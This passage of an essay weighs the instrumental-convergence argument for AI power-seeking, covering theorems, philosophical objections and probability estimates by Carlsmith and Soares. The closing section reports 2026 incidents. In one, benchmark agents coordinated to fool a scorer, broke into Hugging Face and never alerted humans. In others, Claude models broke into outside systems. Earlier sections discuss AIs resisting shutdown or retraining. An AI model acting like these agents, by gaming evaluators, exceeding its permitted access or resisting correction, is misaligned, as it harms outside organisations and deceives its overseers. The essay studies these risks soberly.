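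The difference between 75% and 99.9% comes only from how many end states the model contains. Freitas-Groff faced a similar problem when he counted inventions, since the risk he calculated depended on how he grouped them. Turner's theorem also resembles a base rate in that it has a reference class, which is every possible rearrangement of the rewards, all counted equally. But developers don't assign rewards at random, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some assignments are more likely than others. They reply that it may still be hard to find an assignment that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it, and the 75% is not the probability that a real AI would resist shutdown.

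### What carries over to trained systems

Real AI systems are rarely optimal, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. A follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the assumption of optimality. Its result requires only that the decision-maker be retargetable, meaning that changing its settings would redirect it to different outcomes. This covers any agent that chooses by the expected value of outcomes, even imperfectly. If gaining power brings many more outcomes within reach, most settings will lead the agent to seek it.

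Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicts that trained systems will tend to seek power "insofar as" they optimise the reward function they were trained on. But during training, developers use reward as a signal to adjust the system. An AI rewarded for working code may come to value the reward, or working code, or nothing beyond the habits that earned it good scores. The theorems don't show which of these outcomes training produces.

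If training produced an AI that planned for the long run, controlled its future and had goals nobody had chosen with shutdown in mind, the theorems would be a good reason to expect it to avoid being switched off. They would not show that it would harm anyone, because the simple models contain only one agent. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

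Their paper opens with an older example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who imagined an AI turning the whole planet, people included, into computers in order to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and Anthropic's models proved it in November using existing computers. This doesn't refute Minsky, since those models may not have planned towards the proof in the way he imagined.

### Four philosophical objections

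In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asked what a perfectly rational agent would do if its desires were random. He found that it would be biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping the same desires, and having more choices later. He found no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list of instrumental goals, and concluded that the results only weakly support a forecast of catastrophe.

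The bias against chance may even be reassuring, because fighting humanity would be a gamble for any AI that wasn't sure of winning. Suppose an agent can have outcome A for certain, B for certain, or a coin toss between C and D, and values each outcome at random between 0 and 1. It will choose the coin toss about 29% of the time, rather than a third, because the average of two random values is less likely to be very high than a single value is. A bias towards an option also doesn't make that option likely. An agent that is twice as likely as chance to choose a particular option out of a thousand will still choose it only 0.2% of the time.

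A defender of instrumental convergence can answer that power isn't just one option in a thousand. Bostrom thinks advanced technology could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose, so gaining them gives an AI more choices later, and Gallow accepts a bias towards having more choices. In the table, this bias ranges from weak to overwhelming, depending on how much the AI could do with the extra choices. Gallow's result therefore allows for a strong bias in a very capable AI, but it shows that rationality alone doesn't guarantee one.

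Another philosopher, Christian Tarsney, questions how much the thesis can predict. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But you often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. An AI might have to choose between a large sum of money and the trust of the people who run it. Each makes some things possible that the other doesn't, and there is no neutral way to compare them.

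Tarsney partly answers his own objection. The problem shrinks for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because such power would make almost everything possible. His objection is therefore weakest for the AI that people fear most. And because the thesis predicts little about weaker systems, observing them can't easily confirm or refute it for stronger ones.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue against the idea that a rational AI would protect its final goal. An agent is irrational in the relevant sense if it has a goal and fails to take the necessary means to it. But an agent that gives up its goal no longer has that goal, so it is not failing in this way. An AI that switched from wanting paperclips to wanting staples would therefore not be irrational in this sense.

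This would be good news if it held, since an AI that didn't guard its goals might let people correct them. The natural reply is that the AI would have a reason to resist before its goals changed. Suppose an AI learns at noon that engineers will retrain it at one o'clock. At noon it still wants paperclips and can foresee that retraining will mean fewer of them, so stopping the engineers would serve its current goal. Bostrom's 2003 argument takes this form, because his agent judges each option by the goals it holds at the time.

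The timing problem therefore seems more convincing for an AI that spontaneously drops a goal than for one that expects people to change its goal, and the second case matters more for safety. Gallow's calculations also support Bostrom on this point, since they show a bias towards keeping the same desires. In any case, forecasters want to know what an AI will do, and an AI could resist retraining without being rationally required to.

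Bostrom accepts that goals can change. People who decide to have a child may expect to acquire a new final goal, and he thinks an AI might change its own goals to win the trust of others.

### From having a reason to acting on it

David Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) raises five challenges to theorems like Turner's. His *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) focuses on a gap in the informal argument. Bostrom claims that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, and infers that many agents will pursue them. The inference is doubtful, because agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest to one. For example, robbing your friends would make you richer, but you probably don't consider it, because you care about things other than money.

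Thorstad argues that to predict a catastrophe, you would have to show both that an AI would find power useful and that it cared so little about the consequences that it would accept the complete disempowerment of humanity to get it.

Defenders of the argument can reply that an AI need not be callous by human standards to disregard human freedom if it stands to gain enough. An AI that placed a small value on human freedom and a large one on its own project might respect people's freedom while the project was a factory, but not once the project could fill a galaxy. This reply assumes the AI would sacrifice any value for enough of another. Most people wouldn't accept murder on those terms, and developers may be able to train an AI that wouldn't either. Whether they can is an empirical question that can't be settled by reasoning about incentives.

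The size of the benefit matters too. Nathaniel Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. For the AI with 32 paperclips, building another data centre might raise its confidence in the count from 99.9999% to 99.99999%. A strict maximiser would build it, but an agent that ignored negligible gains would not. Defining intelligence as skill at planning doesn't determine which kind of agent an AI will be.

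### Amodei's objection

Amodei made a similar complaint as an AI developer in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. In the version of the argument Amodei considers, a company trains a model in many settings to achieve many goals, from writing an app to designing a drug. Gaining power helps in most of these settings, so the model learns to seek power in general, and then does so in the real world at people's expense.

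Amodei thinks pessimists have mistaken "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. In his experience, neat stories about AI often turn out to be wrong, especially those about what a model will learn from millions of training environments. He says the pessimists tacitly assume that an AI must have a single narrow goal and pursue it by whatever means work best. Anthropic's researchers have instead found that models pick up many humanlike motives and personas from the human writing they train on, and that later training seems mostly to select among these. Later training can also teach a model how to do a task, so the model doesn't have to work out the means from the goal alone.

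An AI trained to write software might understand that seizing a data centre would improve its chances of finishing, but still begin by opening the code, because its training shaped it to work that way. In 2012, Bostrom expected that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build than one with humanlike values. Language models are evidence against that expectation, at least so far.

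But Amodei also rejects the view that a trained AI is as safe as a robot vacuum cleaner. His argument does not depend on instrumental convergence. Models develop strange behaviours for many reasons, and some of these behaviours are persistent and coherent, of which some may be destructive. An AI might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, decide that humanity deserves to die for its treatment of animals, or conclude that it is in a video game that it wins by killing everyone. It might also have a power-hungry personality. He calls this a real risk, but does not think it is inevitable or, from first principles, even probable.

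His objection applies in both directions, as he seems to recognise. If builders can't predict from first principles that a model will seek power, they can't rule it out that way either. Unpredictability is therefore a good reason to reject certainty of doom, but it gives little support to a low estimate.

### The defenders' answers

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Amodei had attacked a caricature. In *On the Adolescence of Technology*, he replies that power is useful for any goal or complicated set of goals it doesn't directly contradict, and even more useful to an agent that isn't sure what it wants. He adds that an AI that tried to be virtuous or follow rules, instead of judging everything by results, would also conclude that it was good to become more powerful.

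In a passage quoted by a reader of the post, Yudkowsky says that writers use one goal because it is easier to explain, and that an AI that wanted both paperclips and staples would behave just as badly. For example, if an AI always values each paperclip at 2 and each staple at 3, it will put all its steel into whichever gives more value per gram. If extra paperclips become less valuable as they pile up, it will make some of both, but it will still use all the steel. Adding goals therefore makes an AI safer only if one of them protects people or limits the resources the AI takes.

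This answers Amodei's remark about a single narrow goal. It doesn't answer his claim that models may not pursue goals by whatever means work best, since the AI in Yudkowsky's passage is a pure maximiser. Mowshowitz's rule-following AI doesn't answer that claim either, because if it gathers power only in ways its rules allow, those rules may be enough to keep people safe.

Mowshowitz expects this messy psychology to disappear as AI improves, because he thinks it is mainly a way of coping with limited ability. He sees the same change in people who become extremely good at something. The comparison with people supports only half of his conclusion, since a chess grandmaster plays much more like an ideal planner than a beginner does but is no more willing to kill someone for stopping the game.

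Another reader recommended *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence) as a better reply. It predicts that such an AI will lie, cheat and steal by default whenever this benefits it, unless somebody invents new techniques to prevent this. An optimist in the dialogue objects that people and language models are evidence to the contrary, but the paper maintains its prediction.

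Much of the disagreement is about which systems count as evidence. Amodei thinks powerful AI will probably resemble today's language models, in which case their mixed motives are informative. Someone who expects it to work more like an ideal planner will give little weight to those models and a lot to the theorems. Both are choosing a reference class, either existing systems or mathematical agents. As companies train models on longer tasks and reward them for results, the evidence from today's personas may become less relevant. Amodei himself says models' long-term coherence increases with their capability.

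### With and without a goal

Hendrycks and others predict some of the same behaviour from selection. They argue that selection can favour persistence even in a system that has no goal to reason from, because versions that are easy to remove become rarer. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that an intelligent alien would probably care about food, injury and offspring because it had evolved, but that an AI need not value its own survival at all. He thought the AI would preserve itself anyway, because that would help it achieve whatever it did value.

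The two arguments need different conditions:

| | Instrumental convergence | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| What has to exist | One AI that plans towards a lasting goal | Many versions that differ from one another |
| Why the AI persists | It works out that survival helps | Versions that were easier to remove are gone |
| How soon | Once it can see the reason and act on it | Usually after several generations |
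| Copying errors | It has a reason to prevent them | They can supply the variation |
| What would prevent it | Goals or habits that make it accept shutdown | Control over which versions spread |

A company could therefore protect itself against one danger and remain exposed to the other. An AI might have no plans and no objection to shutdown, yet belong to a line of products that customers keep because they are hard to remove. A ban on self-replicating agents would do little about a single AI that sought power while staying on the computers it already used.

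The two can also combine. The chess robot in Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) resists being switched off and makes copies of itself, so it deliberately becomes a replicator. Bostrom adds that software which can copy itself may place little value on any particular copy, as long as its goal survives. Such an AI would have reason to make exact copies, because a copy with a different goal could become a rival. Its descendants would then evolve slowly or not at all, and the danger would come from the original goal.

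An absence of incidents is better evidence against danger from selection than against danger from planning. If copies of an AI are spreading and adapting, defenders can expect to see outbreaks that last longer and grow larger. An AI that planned far ahead might cooperate as long as that served its goal, and Bostrom warns that its behaviour could change at once when it expected to gain more by destroying people. Years of good conduct would reveal little about such an AI if it had never had a real opportunity to behave badly. But someone who uses this to explain away every reassuring observation has the problem AgentMa described, and needs to say in advance what behaviour would count against the theory.

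## Multiplying the steps of a long argument

The argument for the paperclip maximiser has seven steps, and its conclusion doesn't follow if any one of them is false. Arguments like this are conjunctive, and their chance of being right falls quickly as they get longer. If an argument has ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

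Small errors in the steps compound too. Six steps at 80% each give 26%, while six at 90% give 53%, so a forecaster who puts every step at 80% when the correct figure is 90% ends up with about half the correct probability.

These sums work only if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps are true. For two steps, the rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that some company builds a dangerous AI, and a 50% chance that a typical company's safety staff would miss the danger. Multiplying the two gives a 25% chance that a dangerous AI is built and the danger is missed. But the company that builds it may well be one that neglects safety. If its staff have an 80% chance of missing the danger, the chance of both is 40%.

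A disjunctive argument succeeds if at least one of several routes leads to its conclusion. With *n* independent routes, each with probability *p* of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Six routes at 10% each give a 47% chance.

Many public estimates of the risk from AI don't show any steps. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes p(doom), insiders' shorthand for such an estimate, as a best guess and says there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Splitting the guess into steps lets other people see which part they disagree with, though it doesn't make the guess scientific.

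### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt is Carlsmith's (2021) Open Philanthropy report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* It concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what gaining power over people would let them do, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. Carlsmith loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, so people could survive one.

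| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
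| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5% and says he would probably add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. He gave only the new total, so readers can't tell from the note which premises he had changed his mind about.

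He calls the figures unstable. When he put in low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. Even moderate changes to the premises can move the total a lot. Raising every premise by ten percentage points (and the last one to 100%) gives 13%, while lowering every premise by ten points gives 1.6%.

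Carlsmith also records two doubts that come from the outside view. The whole picture feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future are generally wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered. He also doubts himself, because the people he talks to most about AI risk are his friends and colleagues, most of whom are in his life because they worry about it. He says he tried to take both doubts into account "hazily" when choosing his probabilities, so a reader can't tell how much he lowered them.

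Several researchers who reviewed the report gave their own probabilities for the premises. Tarsney's came to an overall risk of 3.5%. Thorstad's came to about 0.00002%, mainly because he gave a 0.1% chance to the premise that safe systems would be much harder to build and 0.5% to the premise that humanity would lose power. Kokotajlo put the overall risk at 65%. People using this format can still disagree widely and give extreme answers.

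### Trump's six stages

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1 in 64. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's method then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but the odds on prediction markets were 74%, and Trump won the nomination.

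Yudkowsky used this example to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, which combines three mistakes:

- People don't adjust their later probabilities enough for the earlier stages having gone through.
- They overlook other routes to the same outcome.
- They tend to choose moderate probabilities, so anyone can push the total towards zero by listing more stages.

The failure to adjust is the hardest to avoid. If each stage had been a coin toss, Trump would have had a 1-in-16 chance of passing the first four. A better explanation is that he was a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, which would also improve his chances in the last two. To get this right in advance, Silver would have had to imagine Trump passing the first four stages and work out what that would imply about his strength. Yudkowsky thinks people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprise than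 when they see one.

He also criticised the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work. In a reply that Yudkowsky added to his post, Kaufman said that his probabilities were already conditional and that he had left out other routes because they seemed much less likely. He wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy. Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) discusses the same criticism. One participant in the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's forecasting team, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

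Kaufman's request was reasonable. Yudkowsky's only real example was a forecast he chose when it was already going badly, and one case chosen that way can't show how often the method fails. The word "fallacy" also makes it easy to dismiss any estimate with several steps without finding a mistake in it. But the three mistakes are real and worth checking for.

The AI estimates provide a small check. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares gave figures for two versions of the argument. He is Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. His figures multiplied to 77% with three premises and 69% with six. He knew about the fallacy and was trying to avoid it, but splitting the argument into more premises still lowered his answer. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, well below the 65%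 he gave as his overall view.

Soares suspects that Carlsmith's 5% comes mostly from the method. He argues that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain will stay near 50% on each step, so six steps lead to about 1.5% and three lead to 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith also tried a version with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. But he had deliberately kept the two versions consistent, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

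Comparing the two men's figures premise by premise is more informative than arguing about the totals:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 100% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 90% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| Humanity loses power | 40% | 95% |
| This is a catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| Product | 5% | 69% |

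Soares's total is about 13 times Carlsmith's. The premises about building safe systems and about humanity losing power together account for a factor of five. Whatever its faults, the multiplication led them to a specific question about the second premise, which is how many AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. Soares thinks there would be few, so he considers the world unlikely to get a costly warning it can survive. Carlsmith replied that he had some sympathy with this view and had been thinking about revising his 40%.

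### Which side gets the steps

Soares thinks the argument for disaster is disjunctive, meaning that a failure at almost any one of many points could be fatal. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), he puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90% because so many things have to go right for humanity to survive. For example, researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, the company that builds the AI has to be able to tell real solutions from fake ones, and governments have to stay out of the way.

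A sceptic can say the same about catastrophe. If it requires all six of Carlsmith's premises to be true, one false premise is enough to avoid it. Carlsmith's appendix includes versions of the argument phrased this way, and they give about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

Soares replies that this is the same list of premises, restated in terms of safety instead of disaster. Someone who gives every premise 50% will get a 1 in 64 chance of disaster and a 63 in 64 chance of safety, so the second figure can't correct a bias in the first. He wants forecasters to split the claim that humanity will be safe into steps as well. In his example, humanity survives until 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers approach safety seriously and competently. If these steps have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only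 22.5%. He says these are not his own figures.

The two lists can't both be right, since one implies a 5% chance of disaster and the other 77.5%. The product of the steps' probabilities is a minimum for the outcome's probability if the steps together are enough to bring it about, since it might also happen in another way, and a maximum if every step is necessary. Carlsmith's premises are together enough for disaster, and he says that his estimate is a lower bound. Soares's example gives a maximum for survival only if people can't survive without all three conditions. Carlsmith objects that they might, since even researchers who weren't very competent could solve an easy problem.

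He thinks some claims do require more things to be true than others. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, multiplying the probabilities is the right method. But where several steps depend on a common cause, he recommends making that cause a premise. In Trump's case, this would have meant asking how likely Trump was to be a very effective campaigner.

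A common cause can greatly change the chance that every step succeeds. Suppose three things have to go right and each has a 50% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all three go right is 12.5%. Now suppose all three depend on whether governments and companies are competent, and there is a 50% chance that they are. If they are competent, they succeed at each task 90% of the time, and if not, 10% of the time. Each task still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all three go right is now 36.5%.

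This raises both the chance that all of Carlsmith's premises are true and the chance that humanity meets all of Soares's conditions. Soares accepts that the chance of survival must be higher than the product of the separate chances on his list, because a world that can solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others. He remains pessimistic because he thinks governments handled COVID-19 badly.

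Disjunctive arguments have their own version of the multiple-stage fallacy, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. Someone might list ten independent routes to disaster and give each a 5% chance because they are reluctant to go lower, which makes the total about 40%. If the true chance of each is 1%, the total should be under 10%.

Max Harms, in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, gives an example of the opposite error to Silver's. If you split the next century into a hundred years and think a 99% chance of surviving each one sounds reasonable, you will conclude that AI has a 63% chance of killing everyone. Harms, another researcher at Soares's institute, was criticising a blogger who had put the risk at 2.6% by listing five things that might prevent disaster. Two of them were that ordinary training would make AI safe, and that better methods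 would do so if ordinary training didn't. The blogger gave each a 70% chance, which implies a 91% chance that one or the other succeeds. Harms complains that the blogger cites some of the same techniques in support of both. If those techniques had already failed once, the second 70% should have been lower.

### Long chains of vague concepts

The forecaster Nuño Sempere accepts some of this criticism but draws a different lesson. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), he notes that dividing the argument into steps, as Carlsmith did, tends to produce low estimates. The method might be biased, or the disaster might really need many things to happen. Sempere would give some probability to each explanation, and he is uneasy that people around him had accepted the first and ignored the second.

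His deeper worry is about the words in the steps. People developed many of the concepts in the 2000s, when they had in mind machines very different from today's language models. An argument can be valid for an ideal planner that wants to control the world but be weak evidence about a system that only partly fits that description. A forecaster might correctly give every step a high probability under one meaning of "goal" or "power" but need a slightly different meaning to get from one step to the next, and multiplying the probabilities wouldn't reveal the error.

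Sempere compares it with the case for a tax on land value. In theory such a tax doesn't distort anyone's decisions, because nobody can make more land. The reasoning looks sound and has persuaded many people, but it leaves out the problem of measuring the land's value separately from that of the buildings on it.

He also thinks the published arguments are a biased sample, which extends Carlsmith's doubt about his friends to a whole field. A small, intelligent community has spent years improving the case for AI risk, and no group has put similar effort into the case against. People who find the idea absurd usually work on something else. A newcomer will therefore find strong arguments for AI risk and hasty ones against it, whichever side is right.

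Sempere still put the chance of doom at around 10%, and he was mainly arguing against people who put it at 80% or more.

### Combining the argument with the base rate

Sempere suggests asking separately what a model of the risk implies, whether the model is roughly correct, and how high the risk is if it isn't. This gives a simple way to combine the inside and outside views:

total risk = *s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

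The total risk is *s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *b*, where *s* is the chance that the argument is sound, *r* is the risk if it is, and *b* is the base rate to use if it isn't. Suppose *s* is 30%, *r* is 50%, and *b* is 0.1%. The total is then 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 0.1%, or about 15%.

Almost all of that comes from the first half of the sum:

| Chance the argument is sound | Base rate otherwise | Total risk |
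|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.1% | 15.1% |
| 30% | 0.01% | 15.0% |
| 30% | 1% | 15.7% |
| 3% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 60% | 0.1% | 30.0% |

Raising the base rate a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%, adds less than one percentage point to the total, while doubling the 30% doubles it. A sceptic who accepts the 50% but wants a total below 1% has to give the argument less than a 2% chance of being sound, which is very confident for a question that has divided able people for years. So a reassuring historical record isn't enough to keep the total low, and the sceptic also needs a strong reason to reject the argument.

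The 15% is an average over two very different possibilities, and in this example there is a 70% chance that the risk is only 0.1%. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates makes the related point that when uncertain steps are multiplied, one low probability is enough to make the whole product low. If each of six steps is equally likely to have a true probability of 30% or 90%, the average risk is 4.7%, but in about two thirds of cases the true risk is lower than that. This is mildly reassuring, because the risk we actually face is probably below the average. But a government that can't tell whether it is should still plan for the average.

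The formula can also lead a forecaster to count the same doubt twice. The 50% has to be the risk assuming the argument is right. Carlsmith's 5% already includes his doubts about each premise and some allowance for the outside view, so using it in place of the 50% would discount for those doubts again and give 1.6%.

The 30% is as much a best guess as any p(doom), but evidence can inform it, such as the record of similar arguments. Somebody would have to collect many-step forecasts about new technologies, written before anyone knew the outcome, and count how many came true. Mueller's list isn't a fair sample because it contains only failed alarms, and even a fair sample would raise the reference class problem again.

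We can also now start to check some of the argument's steps against events. In 2021 Carlsmith gave a 52% chance that by 2070 it would be both possible to build the systems he described and strongly in people's interests to do so. Companies now sell AI agents, and their models have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. If both premises were certain, his other original figures would give a risk of 9.9%. But this progress is weak evidence about whether the rest of the argument is sound, because many sceptics also expected AI to become very capable.

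The most useful evidence would be an observation that the argument's proponents expect and its critics don't. An observation three times as likely if the argument is sound as if it is unsound should raise the 30% to 56% and the total risk to 28%. One that is three times as likely if the argument is unsound should lower them to 12.5% and about 6%. Researchers could look at whether AI systems seek power more often as they get better at planning, and whether training that stops power-seeking in one setting also stops it in others.

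History can help with one of the disputed steps, how people would respond to a serious but survivable AI disaster. Soares points to COVID-19, which he calls a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and bets that governments still won't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith points to the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, after which some countries cut back on nuclear power. These cases could form a proper reference class. However, a base rate for this step has to assume that the earlier steps have happened, and none of these cases involved anything like an AI that plans to prevent people from responding.

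## What AI agents have done when a goal was blocked

The paperclip maximiser argument assumes that an AI will notice that power is useful and act on this. Until recently, support for that assumption came almost entirely from reasoning about how a planner would behave. In 2026, researchers observed what real agents did when something blocked their goals.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well two of its models could hack. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the week that followed.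 Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI let them read about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked.

Some of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness gave no route to the flag. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to pass and found they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used this message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they gained administrator control of one cluster of the site's computers and downloaded four private collections of code.

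Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. They spent days trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI was not running that check, so the agents could have handed in the flags and got full marks.

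Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Most agents had several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer, or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting passwords or computers that the group could share | 66 |
| Looking around in case something useful turned up | 44 |
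| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, the main reason was to understand the scorer. To pass a test, the agents tried to fool the scorer, which led them to look for information about it and then to break into another company. Nobody had asked them to do anything beyond passing the test. They also gathered resources and built tools, which are two of the five intermediate goals Bostrom predicted.

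Several agents risked or deliberately ended their own runs to send the others information about the scorer. Bostrom might not have expected this, since survival is also on his list. One of these agents still had a very large budget left and wrote "Sacrifice rational" before agreeing. Many of them had already seen the flag and thought the scorer would fail them whatever they did, so they had little to lose. But an agent that cared only about its own score would have gained nothing by helping. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents in some settings, and one of its researchers suggested that this could explain the behaviour.

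### What held them back

Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One decided not to take part. Another proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset from an account the group had broken into, and asked the board for consent. The agent that had first found a way into Hugging Face vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the agent that proposed it dropped it.

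The agents' moral qualms rarely changed what they did. One agent summed up its reasons for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it". Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none in which an agent tried to.

Thorstad had argued that agents with several values won't always sacrifice the rest to one of them. A few of these agents fit his description, but most put a test score ahead of whatever value they placed on staying within bounds, even though a test score is much less valuable than the galaxy in the thought experiments. This is the investigation's most worrying finding, and also the one that depends most on taking the agents' written reasoning at face value.

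The investigators had six days and far too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could also redact their report, though they say that, apart from what they flag, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They had no access to the model behind about 95% of the activity, so they couldn't change one feature of the situation and run it again, which would have been the best way to find out why the agents acted as they did.

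### How many, out of how many

Seven hundred of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had started joined the attack, or no more than 3.5% if there were at least 20,000. But among the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, more than 90% joined. Agents that had met the others were far more likely to take part. Because the agents were copying and recruiting one another, the 700 cases are closer to a single event than to 700 separate decisions.

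According to OpenAI's figures, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The same models were working on both kinds, so this is good evidence that being stuck led them to look for other means.

OpenAI also found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to use the board. Someone who accepts the instrumental convergence thesis would expect this, because more reasoning allows more planning. But a longer run also gives an agent more time to find the board by chance. If the chance of finding it were 0.1% an hour, an agent would have a 0.1% chance in a one-hour run and a 4.7% chance in a two-day run, even if it planned no better in the longer run.

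Anthropic has also had incidents, with fewer agents involved and many more runs searched. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the internet. The company found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It had missed some transcripts in that search, and found the fourth case in August while collecting material to share with METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious.

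In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%.

| What happened | Cases | Out of | Rate |
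|---|---|---|---|
| Agents joined the Hugging Face attack | Over 90% | 533 agents on the board at the time | Over 90% |
| The same | About 700 | Tens of thousands of agents started | At most about 3.5% |
| Mythos 5 exceeded the scope of a test | 9 | 43 runs | 21% |
| Claude broke into outside systems | 3 | 141,000 transcripts from hacking tests | 1 in 47,000 |
| The same, after a wider search | 4 | 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 1 in 120 million |

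The last two rows differ by a factor of about 2,500, although they describe almost the same incidents. Most of the 481 million transcripts gave Claude no opportunity to break into anything, so including them lowers the rate but reveals little about Claude. A forecast of what an agent will do when it is stuck would ideally count only the runs in which it met an obstacle and had a real way around it. The 43 runs come closest, but in those the Institute had told the model to hack and had switched off the safeguards Anthropic builds into its public models, and most people who use AI do neither.

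The rate also depends on whether it is counted per output or per job. Anthropic's monitoring found that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, got round a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the model's safety tests. A completion is a single output, and an agent may produce a thousand of them in one long job. If the rate were 0.01% and the cases were independent, nearly 10% of such jobs would contain at least one case.

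### Outside the hacking tests

An agent that is already hacking for a test has only a short way to go to hack something else. The behaviour in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) is therefore more informative in one respect, even though it did much less harm. The review, published in October, sorts the cases into four kinds:

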